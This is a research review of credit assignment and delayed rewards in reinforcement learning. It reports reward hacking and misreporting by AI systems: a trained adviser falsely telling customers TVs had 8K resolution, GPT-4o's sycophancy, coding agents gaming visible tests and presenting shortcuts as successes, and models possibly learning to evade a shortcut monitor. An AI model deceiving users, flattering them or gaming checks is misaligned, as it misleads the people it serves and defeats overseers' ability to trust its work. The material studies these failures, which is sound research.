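No credit assignment method can trace a reward to its cause before the agent has received that reward, and agents receive near rewards first. An agent choosing at random between two options makes twenty correct choices in a row about once in a million tries (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). It receives a reward that needs only one correct choice in about half of its tries. By the time it first makes all twenty correct choices, it has collected the near reward about half a million times.

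A learning agent does worse than a random one because training on the nearby reward reduces exploration. Suppose training lowers the probability of each correct choice on the long course from 50% to 40%. The chance of making all twenty correct choices then drops from one in a million to about one in 91 million. In the Deep Sea test, small penalties kept agents away from the distant reward. A small nearby reward can do the same, even if the agent would assign credit perfectly for any reward it found. Park and colleagues avoided this problem in their lock by supplying the data, so their results apply only after the agent has seen the far end of the chain.

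### Moving credit to the cause

If the delay between a choice and its result causes the trouble, an algorithm can try to remove it by giving the reward at the choice itself. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a neural network on finished episodes to predict their returns. It then runs the network through each episode and rewards each step by the change in predicted return. Suppose the network predicts −4.5 before the robot's choice, because the robot skips the check half the time, and −9 once it has skipped. Skipping then gets a reward of −4.5 immediately, and the breakdown thirty steps later adds nothing because the prediction already includes it.

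RUDDER redistributes the return of each episode without changing its total, so the best policy stays the same. This holds even if its network assigns credit to the wrong steps, although learning is then slower. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than methods based on whole returns and exponentially faster than TD(λ), a temporal-difference method. On Atari games, it improved PPO's scores, most of all in games with delayed rewards.

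The network can easily assign credit wrongly. Late in the shift, a nearly dead battery predicts the breakdown as well as the skipped check does, and a network that relies on the battery reading assigns no blame to the skipped check. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. Later methods decompose the return with less computation. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that spreads the return evenly over all steps and another that fits it to random selections of steps.

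Hindsight credit assignment measures how much more often an action occurs in episodes with a given result than in episodes overall. It divides the action's probability given that result by its overall probability. If the robot skips the check on half of all shifts but on every shift that ends in a breakdown, the ratio for skipping is 2. If it takes the ramp on 30% of all shifts and on 30% of those that end in a breakdown, the ratio is 1, so the method assigns no extra blame to taking the ramp.

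*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren et al., 2026) shows that in some tasks the ratio for success simplifies to the probability of success after the action divided by the probability before it. If the robot finishes half of all its shifts but every shift that begins with a check, checking has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2. The result requires that each action has a fixed effect, that the task either succeeds or fails, and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. An algorithm then has to estimate only one number per state, the probability of success from that state.

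### One score for a whole attempt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train a language model without a critic. It compares several attempts at the same task and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's mean. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token of a successful attempt then gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and every token of a failed one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

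Within one attempt, these scores don't distinguish good steps from bad ones, but averaging them over the group gives some information about individual steps. An action that occurs once in each of the eight attempts gets a total of zero. One that occurs in both successes and three of the failures gets +0.35 on average, so training makes it more likely. But a group of eight gives only a rough average, and in long tasks few actions recur exactly. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This usually happens when success requires a long sequence of steps that the model rarely completes.

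GiGPO, an extension of GRPO, also compares attempts that pass through the same state. It gives each action a second score based on how well the attempts went from that state onward. Researchers often test such methods on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, in which the agent must find and buy a suitable product.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies hindsight credit to these tasks with a method called HCAPO. After an attempt, HCAPO shows the model the successful outcome and measures how probable each of its earlier actions becomes. Actions more probable than the average for that attempt get extra credit. In successful attempts, HCAPO cancels negative hindsight scores so that a doubtful judgment can't penalize a step that may have helped.

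*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, which keeps GiGPO's two scores but adjusts their proportions at every step. It gives more weight to the step-level score when the model's response was improbable, on the reasoning that improbable responses tend to mark real decisions. A response of average improbability gets 75% of its credit from the step-level score, and one at least twice as improbable on the method's scale gets all its credit from that score. The table shows published success rates for 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

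| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| GACA | 98.18% | 83.59% |

HCAPO reached 96.9% on ALFWorld when Tan and colleagues also spread each step's credit over its neighbours. GraphHCA estimates success probabilities by merging the states of all attempts into one graph. It improved on GRPO by up to 24.6 percentage points on ALFWorld and avoids HCAPO's extra pass through the language model, which takes about 10 seconds.

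Better credit assignment explains only part of these gains. The GACA paper quotes its GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier work with different training conditions. It also reports a more direct comparison on ALFWorld, with a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters:

| Credit used in the same training set-up | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Whole attempt only | 85.94% |
| Step level only | 84.60% |
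| Best fixed mixture | 93.05% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the steps | 88.54% |
| GACA | 96.88% |

The quoted score for GRPO at this size is 72.8%, about 13 points below the model trained in GACA's own set-up with only whole-attempt credit. More than half of GACA's apparent 24-point gain over GRPO therefore comes from something other than its credit method. The remaining 11 points are better evidence for the method, and the drop in score from shuffling shows that it matters which steps get the finer credit. However, each figure comes from a single training run and the checkpoint that did best in validation.

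Methods that run extra continuations from selected steps can improve a model through the added sampling alone, even if the credit gets no better. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) controls for this with a version of GRPO that uses the same extra sampling budget for additional whole attempts. HCAPO has a different weakness, because its hindsight score is the model's own estimate of what a successful attempt would contain. Zhang treats such scores as predictions rather than measurements of an action's effect, unless someone has checked them against actual reruns.

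*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does check the model's judgment of which turns mattered, using other attempts instead of reruns. The agent periodically summarizes its work and cites the earlier turns that mattered. A cited turn in a successful attempt gets extra credit unless a failed attempt cites a similar turn. Without such a check, the model could cite every turn and make the citations useless. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test used only 83 held-out questions, so these gains amount to about seven and five questions.

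### Finer credit can reward luck

Step-level scores divide the same few attempts into smaller groups, which makes each comparison less reliable. *AdaStep* (2026) describes these scores as subject to noise in the returns, and *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how that noise can favour the wrong action. In its ALFWorld example, eight attempts pass through the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The other takes action B and succeeds, so B has the higher success rate on the basis of one attempt.

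GiGPO compares the eight results with their mean of 0.875. Each success gets about +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. Action B therefore gets +0.38, while action A averages −0.05. Training favours B because of one successful attempt, although A may well be the better action.

Such cases become more common as the model improves. Li and colleagues counted the states in which the model had taken at least one action repeatedly, though it might have tried others only once. The share of these states rose from 9% to 28% during training. The rise also shows the policy concentrating on the actions it already chose most often, the same loss of exploration that makes long courses of action harder to find. Late in training, the rewards began to fluctuate.

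Li and colleagues' method, ECPO, pulls the estimate for a rarely tried action towards the average for that state, and reduces the step-level score where the choice of action explains little of the variation in results. In the example, the choice between A and B explains only about 2% of the variation, so ECPO gives the step-level score almost no influence. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ECPO beat GiGPO by 5.2 points on ALFWorld and 7.3 on WebShop. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains shrank to 1.1 and 2.3 points.

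### Poor learning without impatience

People also neglect late results, and it is seldom possible to tell from their choices alone whether they are impatient or have learned badly. Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026), in *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, separated the two by paying everyone at the end. Subjects chose repeatedly between options worth different numbers of points. They saw part of an option's points immediately and the rest after their next choice. Both parts counted equally towards the final payment, so subjects had no reason to prefer the early part. The display also showed which choice had earned which points.

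Subjects nonetheless gave the immediate points 2.4 times the weight of the delayed ones in the first study and 1.4 times in the second. In the first study, they chose correctly 88% of the time when the immediate points favoured the better option, but only 53% of the time, close to chance, when those points favoured the worse one. The bias grew with practice. It also appeared in 57 people who first watched another person make 63 choices, so it doesn't depend on feeling that one caused the result.

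In the first study, the researchers fitted a learning model to the choices and found a learning rate of 0.27 for immediate points and 0.14 for delayed ones. In a later study, subjects also remembered the delayed points less accurately. Both findings suggest that people learned less from the delayed information. However, the effect of a lower learning rate alone should shrink with practice, and here the bias increased.

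A comparison of models across 263 people in four studies was also inconclusive. A model with no bias fitted 33% of the people best, one with only unequal weights fitted 31%, one with only unequal learning rates fitted 13%, and one with both fitted 22%. The unequal weights are mathematically equivalent to discounting the delayed points during learning. The experiment therefore shows that people can act as if they discounted late rewards even when they gain nothing by it, but it doesn't show where the delayed points lose their influence.

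The bias is only weakly linked to ordinary impatience. In the first study, people with a stronger bias were also more impatient in hypothetical choices between money today and money in a month, but a later study found no such relationship. Cotet and colleagues gave their subjects an easier problem than the robot's by always showing them which choice had earned the points. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* (Maulhardt, Solway and Charpentier, 2026) studies the harder case, in which a reward follows several events and people have to work out which one caused it.

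## Shortcuts: when reward is paid before the consequences arrive

The feedback window is the period in which events can still change the reward for an action. In the earlier example, it closes on delivery, ten steps before the breakdown, so training never records the breakdown. The robot therefore skips the battery check, even if it has unlimited experience, counts late losses in full and traces each one to its cause.

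Under discounting, a large enough penalty still deters the robot. With γ = 0.9 and a breakdown thirty steps away, any loss above about 24 makes checking the better choice. But a loss that arrives after the window closes has no effect, however large it is. A longer optimization horizon doesn't help, because the update can only include recorded losses.

An early reward does no harm if the supervisor who sets it can predict what will happen. Suppose the supervisor looks at the battery as the robot leaves, estimates the chance of a breakdown as q, and immediately subtracts the expected loss from the reward. Skipping the check then yields 1 − 10q, which is negative when q is above 0.1. This works only while the robot can't influence the estimate. If the supervisor relies on the robot's own charge display, a robot that learns to display a full battery can skip the check and keep its reward.

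### Sooner or cheaper

Some shortcuts are attractive because the reward comes sooner. Others are attractive because the reward is easier to get, and even a far-sighted agent may take these. Suppose the depot applies no discounting and keeps the account open long after the shift. The battery is full, so there will be no breakdown, but the depot wants readings at steps 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 for its maintenance records. Each reading costs the robot 1 in lost time, and the depot immediately fines it 10 for any reading missing from the log. At the start of the shift, the robot can spend 3 to make the log show readings it never takes.

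With γ = 1, the false log saves 5 and costs 3, so the robot gains 2 by falsifying it. With γ = 0.9, the savings are worth only about 0.53 at the start of the shift, and the robot does better by taking the readings. Here the impatient robot is honest and the patient one cheats. (The section on training with a short horizon on purpose returns to such multi-step schemes.)

In general, if both routes lead to the same reward R at the same time, the shortcut pays when

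q_s R − c_s > q_h R − c_h,

where q is the chance of getting the reward, c is the cost of trying, and the subscripts stand for the shortcut and the honest route. Delay does not appear in this condition. Keeping the account open longer helps only if someone notices the missing result before it closes.

### Ratings before and after a purchase

A customer who rates an AI adviser at the end of a conversation does so before acting on the advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such ratings are used as the reward. They trained two small Llama models to advise customers who were shopping, choosing a restaurant or picking an online course. A larger Llama model simulated the customers.

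In the shopping task, the adviser saw a table of three products with their prices and eight features each. The customer couldn't see the features and had one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. After the conversation, the customer bought one of the products or nothing. The researchers calculated the customer's true utility as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1.
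- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1.

For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons in which the simulated customer chose the better of two conversations. In one version, the customer judged the service right after the conversation. In the other, called hindsight simulation, a language model simulated the result of the purchase, and the customer learned whether the product met the requirement before judging.

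The table shows results for the smaller adviser in the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO trained the adviser using a reward model fitted to the comparisons, while Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trained it directly on the comparisons.

| Method | Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
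| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. Average utility was −0.71, and because only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement. In one example, this adviser falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the adviser trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. The average utility for the adviser trained with hindsight was 0.18, still only a little better than buying nothing.

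Liang and colleagues explain the result by arguing that an immediate rating is a forecast, in which the customer estimates how useful the product will be from what they believe after the conversation. The adviser shapes those beliefs, so it can earn a better rating by making the customer too optimistic, just as the robot could by showing a full battery. For a hindsight rating, the outcome comes from a simulation that doesn't use the adviser's claims about the product. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the adviser can't make its errors more favourable by lying. This would explain why even the adviser's own small model worked as the simulator.

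The researchers also derive how far the window must extend. If raters see N steps of consequences, the measured difference between two advisers is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the customer's own discount factor. For γ = 0.9, the largest possible error is 9 times the range of rewards with N = 0, which corresponds to immediate feedback, and about 0.38 times the range with N = 30. As γ approaches 1, the bound grows without limit. It therefore offers no guarantee to customers who care about distant consequences as much as near ones.

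The experiment changes both when the rater gives the rating and what the rater knows. A television's resolution is already fixed during the conversation, so a rater who could see the product table would catch a lie about 8K without waiting. The results therefore show the harm of rating advice without the relevant facts. Waiting is one way to get those facts, and it may be the only reliable way when the consequence, such as a breakdown, hasn't happened yet.

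Liang and colleagues then tested advisers built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 200 people recruited online. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people talked to the adviser trained on immediate feedback and ten to the one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

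| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two advisers' first ratings barely differed, so a company that collected only those ratings would have no reason to choose the better adviser. The first ratings of the adviser trained on immediate feedback also had no significant correlation with true utility.

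These people chose among prewritten questions and answers and didn't spend their own money. Simulated customers had supplied all the training feedback. People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so an adviser that talked someone out of a good purchase could still get a good rating.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem may have affected ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

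OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

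OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. None of its release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, and its general tests of behaviour looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but a small share of users tried it and seemed to like it, and the company released it. Such trials measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. To the extent that they rely on quick approval, they miss the same late harms as the new reward signal, because both collect feedback before those harms appear.

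The two posts do not establish what caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI gave only an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. OpenAI published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs ratings, and no evidence on whether users came to regret replies they had liked. Some people may go on enjoying flattery for months, so training on later satisfaction ratings could reward it too. The RLHS experiment is better evidence about the effect of early feedback because it compared advisers trained on different feedback.

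### Coding agents and their tests

A coding agent often gets its last feedback when the automated tests finish, and users find the remaining faults later. Researchers usually call an agent's shortcuts reward hacking. Most of the studies below test models that have already been trained, so the "reward" is a score that the agent tries to raise during the task but that isn't used to train it further.

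*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. Held-out tests combined the same features as a real user would, without adding requirements beyond the written specification. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test requires both in one query. The researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the visible and held-out tests.

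Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed the held-out ones. In one database task, an agent passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones because it had built each feature as a separate piece that couldn't share information with the others. Such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits. Weaker models had larger gaps between visible and held-out scores, mostly because they did worse on the held-out tests, so much of the gap reflects a limited ability to build large systems. Passing the visible tests this way is still a shortcut, but it isn't evidence that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

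Selecting by visible score can make a rare exploit the final product. In one run on a C compiler task, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the run, it produced a program that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the second program because it compared only visible scores.

Adding combined tests to the visible set effectively widened the feedback window, with mixed results. On a database task the gap shrank from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler task it grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help when the agent can do the work and lacks only the signal, but can backfire when the work is too hard.

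### How often agents try, and what it costs them

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for exploit attempts in 1,300 runs on 20 tasks that would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents had between 2 and 10 hours. No combination of model and software tools solved more than 30% of the tasks. With help from a language model, the researchers inspected the full record of each run and found at least one attempted exploit in 13.8% of runs and at least one submitted exploit in 10.2%. None of the submitted exploits they identified earned a reward.

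Attempted exploits used 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. If an honest run succeeds 30% of the time, a shortcut that uses 0.45 times as many tokens needs to work only 13.5% of the time to earn the same reward per token, and one that uses 0.05 times as many needs to work only 1.5% of the time. Agents in these tests received their score only at the end, whichever route they took, so the shortcut's advantage was that it used fewer tokens.

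The success rate of zero depends on the benchmark's defences. Before release, its developers used agents to look for weaknesses and fixed 12 exploits found this way. During scoring, further checks set the reward to zero when they detected a known kind of cheating. The audit can miss exploits that leave no trace and count them as honest successes, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

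Models differed widely on the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26.0% of its runs and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Training may explain some of the difference. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tasks that use tools, links reinforcement learning to a rise in exploits from 0.6% to 13.9% in a comparison involving DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

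### Recognizing a shortcut and taking it anyway

An agent that takes a shortcut may not have noticed that the result is worthless. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small data-analysis tasks. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. In two of the three tasks, the data also contained a real pattern that an honest agent could learn. The third had no such pattern, so an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to learn.

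Two language-model judges classified an average of 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. The rates were 82.5% and 72.5% on the tasks with a real pattern and 16.3% on the one without. The judges agreed that 681 runs were reward hacking, and another model read what the agents had written in those runs:

| What the agent wrote | Share of the 681 runs |
|---|---|
| Named the shortcut and presented it as a success | 42.7% |
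| Questioned whether the method was valid | 16.6% |
| Raised only general concerns about overfitting or generalization | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 0.9% |

In 59.3% of these runs, the agent either identified the specific shortcut or questioned the method. These labels don't show whether the agent recognized the problem before choosing the shortcut or only when describing it afterwards.

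The agents may have thought they were following instructions, since the basic prompt asked for the best public score and banned only some ways of getting it. An agent could reasonably treat a pattern in the supplied data as fair to use. Prasad and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with an explicit rule against shortcuts that would make the public score misleading. The shortcut rate fell by only 6.2 points, to 54.0%. Much of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points.

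The rule changed how the agents described their work more than it changed the work itself. Among matched pairs of runs in which the agent took the shortcut under both prompts, it questioned the shortcut's validity in 9.7% of runs without the rule and 26.5% of runs with it.

### Closing off known shortcuts

If instructions have little effect, engineers can make shortcuts less likely to succeed. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without reducing task success. This implies that the rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

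In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team looked for shortcuts that remain after such hardening. They trained a model to repair software, with automated tests supplying the reward. They had first removed records that could reveal the correct repair and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it. The model passed the tests in 59.99% of its attempts overall. Attempts that showed any of five known kinds of suspicious behaviour, such as tampering with the tests, passed less often, between 41% and 57% of the time.

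The agent actively sought out an existing solution in only 4.32% of attempts, but those attempts passed 72.34% of the time. This correlation is weak and doesn't prove that searching caused the success, since the agent may have searched more often on easier tasks. It does show that closing known gaps in an environment doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of looking for new ones.

The team then added a monitor that examined each attempt from start to finish during training and reduced the reward for suspected shortcuts. Reviewers kept updating the monitor's list of suspicious patterns as the model changed. The table shows average results on three tests of software repair. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

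| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model succeeded honestly far more often, yet its total pass rate was almost 8 points lower. An engineer who looked only at the total would have chosen the wrong model. However, the same monitor was used to train the model and to classify successes as honest. The model could have learned to avoid detection in some cases, and the table can't show how many.

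### Do longer tasks make shortcuts worse?

Zhao and colleagues give the most direct support for the claim that longer tasks make shortcuts worse. In *SpecBench*, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But larger programs are also harder to build, and size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

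One comparison suggests that program size alone does not determine the gap. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under continuous human supervision, using a much larger set of tests. The compiler is longer than any program in their benchmark, but its gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for unsupervised agents on the compiler task. It compiled most valid programs correctly. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which its original tests had never covered.

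Task length can also mean the number of attempts an agent makes to improve its work. *SpecBench* includes earlier work by the same team that kept the tasks fixed and let agents optimize programs for graphics chips. In 26.4% of cases after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100, the visible score improved but performance in realistic use did not. Agents may run out of real improvements early and spend later steps finding quirks of the test. These results are better evidence than the comparison of program sizes because task difficulty stayed the same.

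The other studies point to the difficulty of honest work rather than to length:

| Study | What changed | Effect on shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Datasets grew from 100 to 100,000 rows, which probably made the real pattern easier to learn | The rate fell from 70.7% to 47.9% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Tasks became harder | Models that had almost never used exploits began to use them more |

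The decline with dataset size did not occur in the task where the shortcut was most tempting. *SWE-Marathon* includes only long tasks, so it can't settle the question, but it shows that models don't necessarily cheat on long tasks. On the same 20 tasks, the rate of submitted exploits ranged from zero to 26% across models.

These results fit the earlier condition for when a shortcut is worth taking. A longer task usually makes honest work take more effort and succeed less often, while the shortcut may take hardly any more effort. A longer task also gives the agent more opportunities to find a shortcut. But it need not make the shortcut more worthwhile if honest work stays manageable or defences keep the shortcut from working. A cleaner test would lengthen tasks without making any part harder, for example by joining tasks of equal difficulty into chains of different lengths.

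## What counts as planning, and how far ahead a planner sees

A planner can counter short-sighted behaviour only as far ahead as it can predict. It simulates a limited number of steps, because the possible futures multiply with every step and errors in the world model build up. For everything after that, it relies on the critic. With a lookahead of H steps, the usual rule is to choose the sequence of actions with the highest

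predicted reward over the next H steps + γᴴ × V(state reached after H steps),

where the predicted rewards carry the same discounts as in the return. The planner normally carries out only the first action of this sequence and then plans again from the new state.

### A short-sighted critic makes a short-sighted planner

Suppose the delivery robot plans with H = 5 and γ = 1, and skipping the battery check leads to a breakdown eight steps later. The planner simulates five steps and predicts only a reward of 1 for skipping. Skipping therefore scores 1 + V, where V is the critic's value for being five steps into the drive on a flat battery. Checking scores 0. If the critic has learned nothing about breakdowns, V is 0 and the planner skips the check, even if its world model is perfect. It checks only if V is below −1.

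Replanning at every step may not prevent the breakdown. Four steps into the drive, the simulated steps include the breakdown, but the nearest charger may already be out of reach.

Lookahead makes the critic's task easier. With one-step temporal-difference learning and a learning rate of 0.1, a robot without a planner needs about 48 breakdowns for the loss to pass back through eight states and outweigh the gain of 1. With a planning horizon of H = 5, the loss has to pass back through only four states, which takes about 19 breakdowns. With H = 9, an accurate world model predicts the breakdown, so the critic no longer needs to predict it.

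A planner without a critic ignores everything beyond its lookahead. Wang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a planner falls short of the best return by at least the largest single reward times (T − 1)/(H + 1), rounded down, where T is the length of the episode and H is the length of the lookahead. With T = 31 and H = 5, this shortfall is at least five times the largest reward. The proof uses environments in which every reward lies one step beyond the lookahead.

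A larger H doesn't help if the robot's rewards stop at delivery, because the planner can predict the breakdown but attaches no penalty to it.

### Changing the outcome

Psychologists test whether an animal plans by changing what its actions lead to. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) call an action goal-directed if it responds to changes in both its effect and how much that effect is worth. In a typical test, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and returns the rat to the lever. The lever delivers nothing during the test, so the rat can't learn to press less by receiving food it no longer wants. If it presses less, it must be using what it knows about the lever's effect. After long training, rats tend to keep pressing in this test, although they soon stop if the lever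 delivers the unwanted food.

Balleine and Dezfouli warn that an action can fail this test without being a habit. The animal may be planning badly because it is confused or forgetful, or because it fails to connect its beliefs about the outcome with its desire for it.

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a similar test for learning programs, named after "local change adaptation". The agent first learns a world with two exits at opposite ends, one worth 4 and the other 2, so it heads for the first exit from almost everywhere. The researchers then cut the first exit's reward to 1 and let the agent experience the change only from close by, behind a one-way passage, so that it sees nothing of the rest of the world. When they return it to the middle, an agent that plans well with an accurate model should go straight to the other exit.

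LoCA regret measures how much more training the agent needs before it does so. It counts training steps, weighting each by the share of test runs that still fail. The table shows results from a small grid world.

| Method | LoCA regret in training steps |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, without a world model | 39,520 |
| Sarsa, without a world model | 14,920 |
| World model, with one value update per step | 1,720 |
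| World model, with full planning | 0 |

The researchers also tested MuZero, a planner that uses a learned model and critic and had set records on Atari games. On a simple task in which a weak car must climb a hill, its best regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, which has no model. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa, but it still needed retraining after a change that an ideal planner would have handled at once.

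An outdated critic may be part of the reason. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) compared two simple planners that differed only in which values they updated. One updated the values of randomly chosen states, and the other updated only the value of the state it was in. They learned the original task about equally well. After the change, only the planner that updated random states switched to the better exit. The other had learned the new reward, but its values for the rest of the world were still wrong, and it mostly wandered back and forth. It earned less than Sarsa, which kept going to the old exit and collecting a reward of 1. Wan and colleagues believe that MuZero has a similar fault, because it updates values only for states it has visited.

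The world model can also be out of date. Wan and colleagues found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two methods that learn world models from images, failed the LoCA test whether or not the researchers cleared their stored experience. If the old experience stayed, the model kept overestimating the changed reward, and if it was cleared, the model forgot the rewards everywhere else. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) shows that both methods could adapt to local changes in reward when their memory discarded old samples selectively. A poor LoCA result therefore doesn't prove that an agent lacks a planner, just as a rat that keeps pressing the lever may not be acting from habit.

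### Plans inside an agent built without a planner

An agent may plan even if nobody gave it a planner. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a neural network called DRC, which keeps a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move. It learned from reward alone, without a world model or a search procedure.

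Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. To find such sequences, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would later arrive there and from which direction. These probes were far more accurate than similar ones given only the board, so the network had already computed much of the answer. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

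A network can contain information that it never uses, so the researchers also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They changed the network's internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as the path to take. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates for edits to each of the network's three layers, with random edits of similar size for comparison.

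| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

These results are strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it rests largely on examples in which the network planned a blocked route and then replaced it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) distinguish having a plan from searching, which means generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They could predict their own DRC network's box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but they found no sign that it assigned a value to each plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense.

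*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later gave a more detailed account, based on the network's weights. It found that the network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the route and erases it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. So the network does compare alternatives, although its method differs from a textbook search. The researchers also identified the parts of the network's memory that hold the routes. Erasing what these parts had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when the remaining parts were erased.

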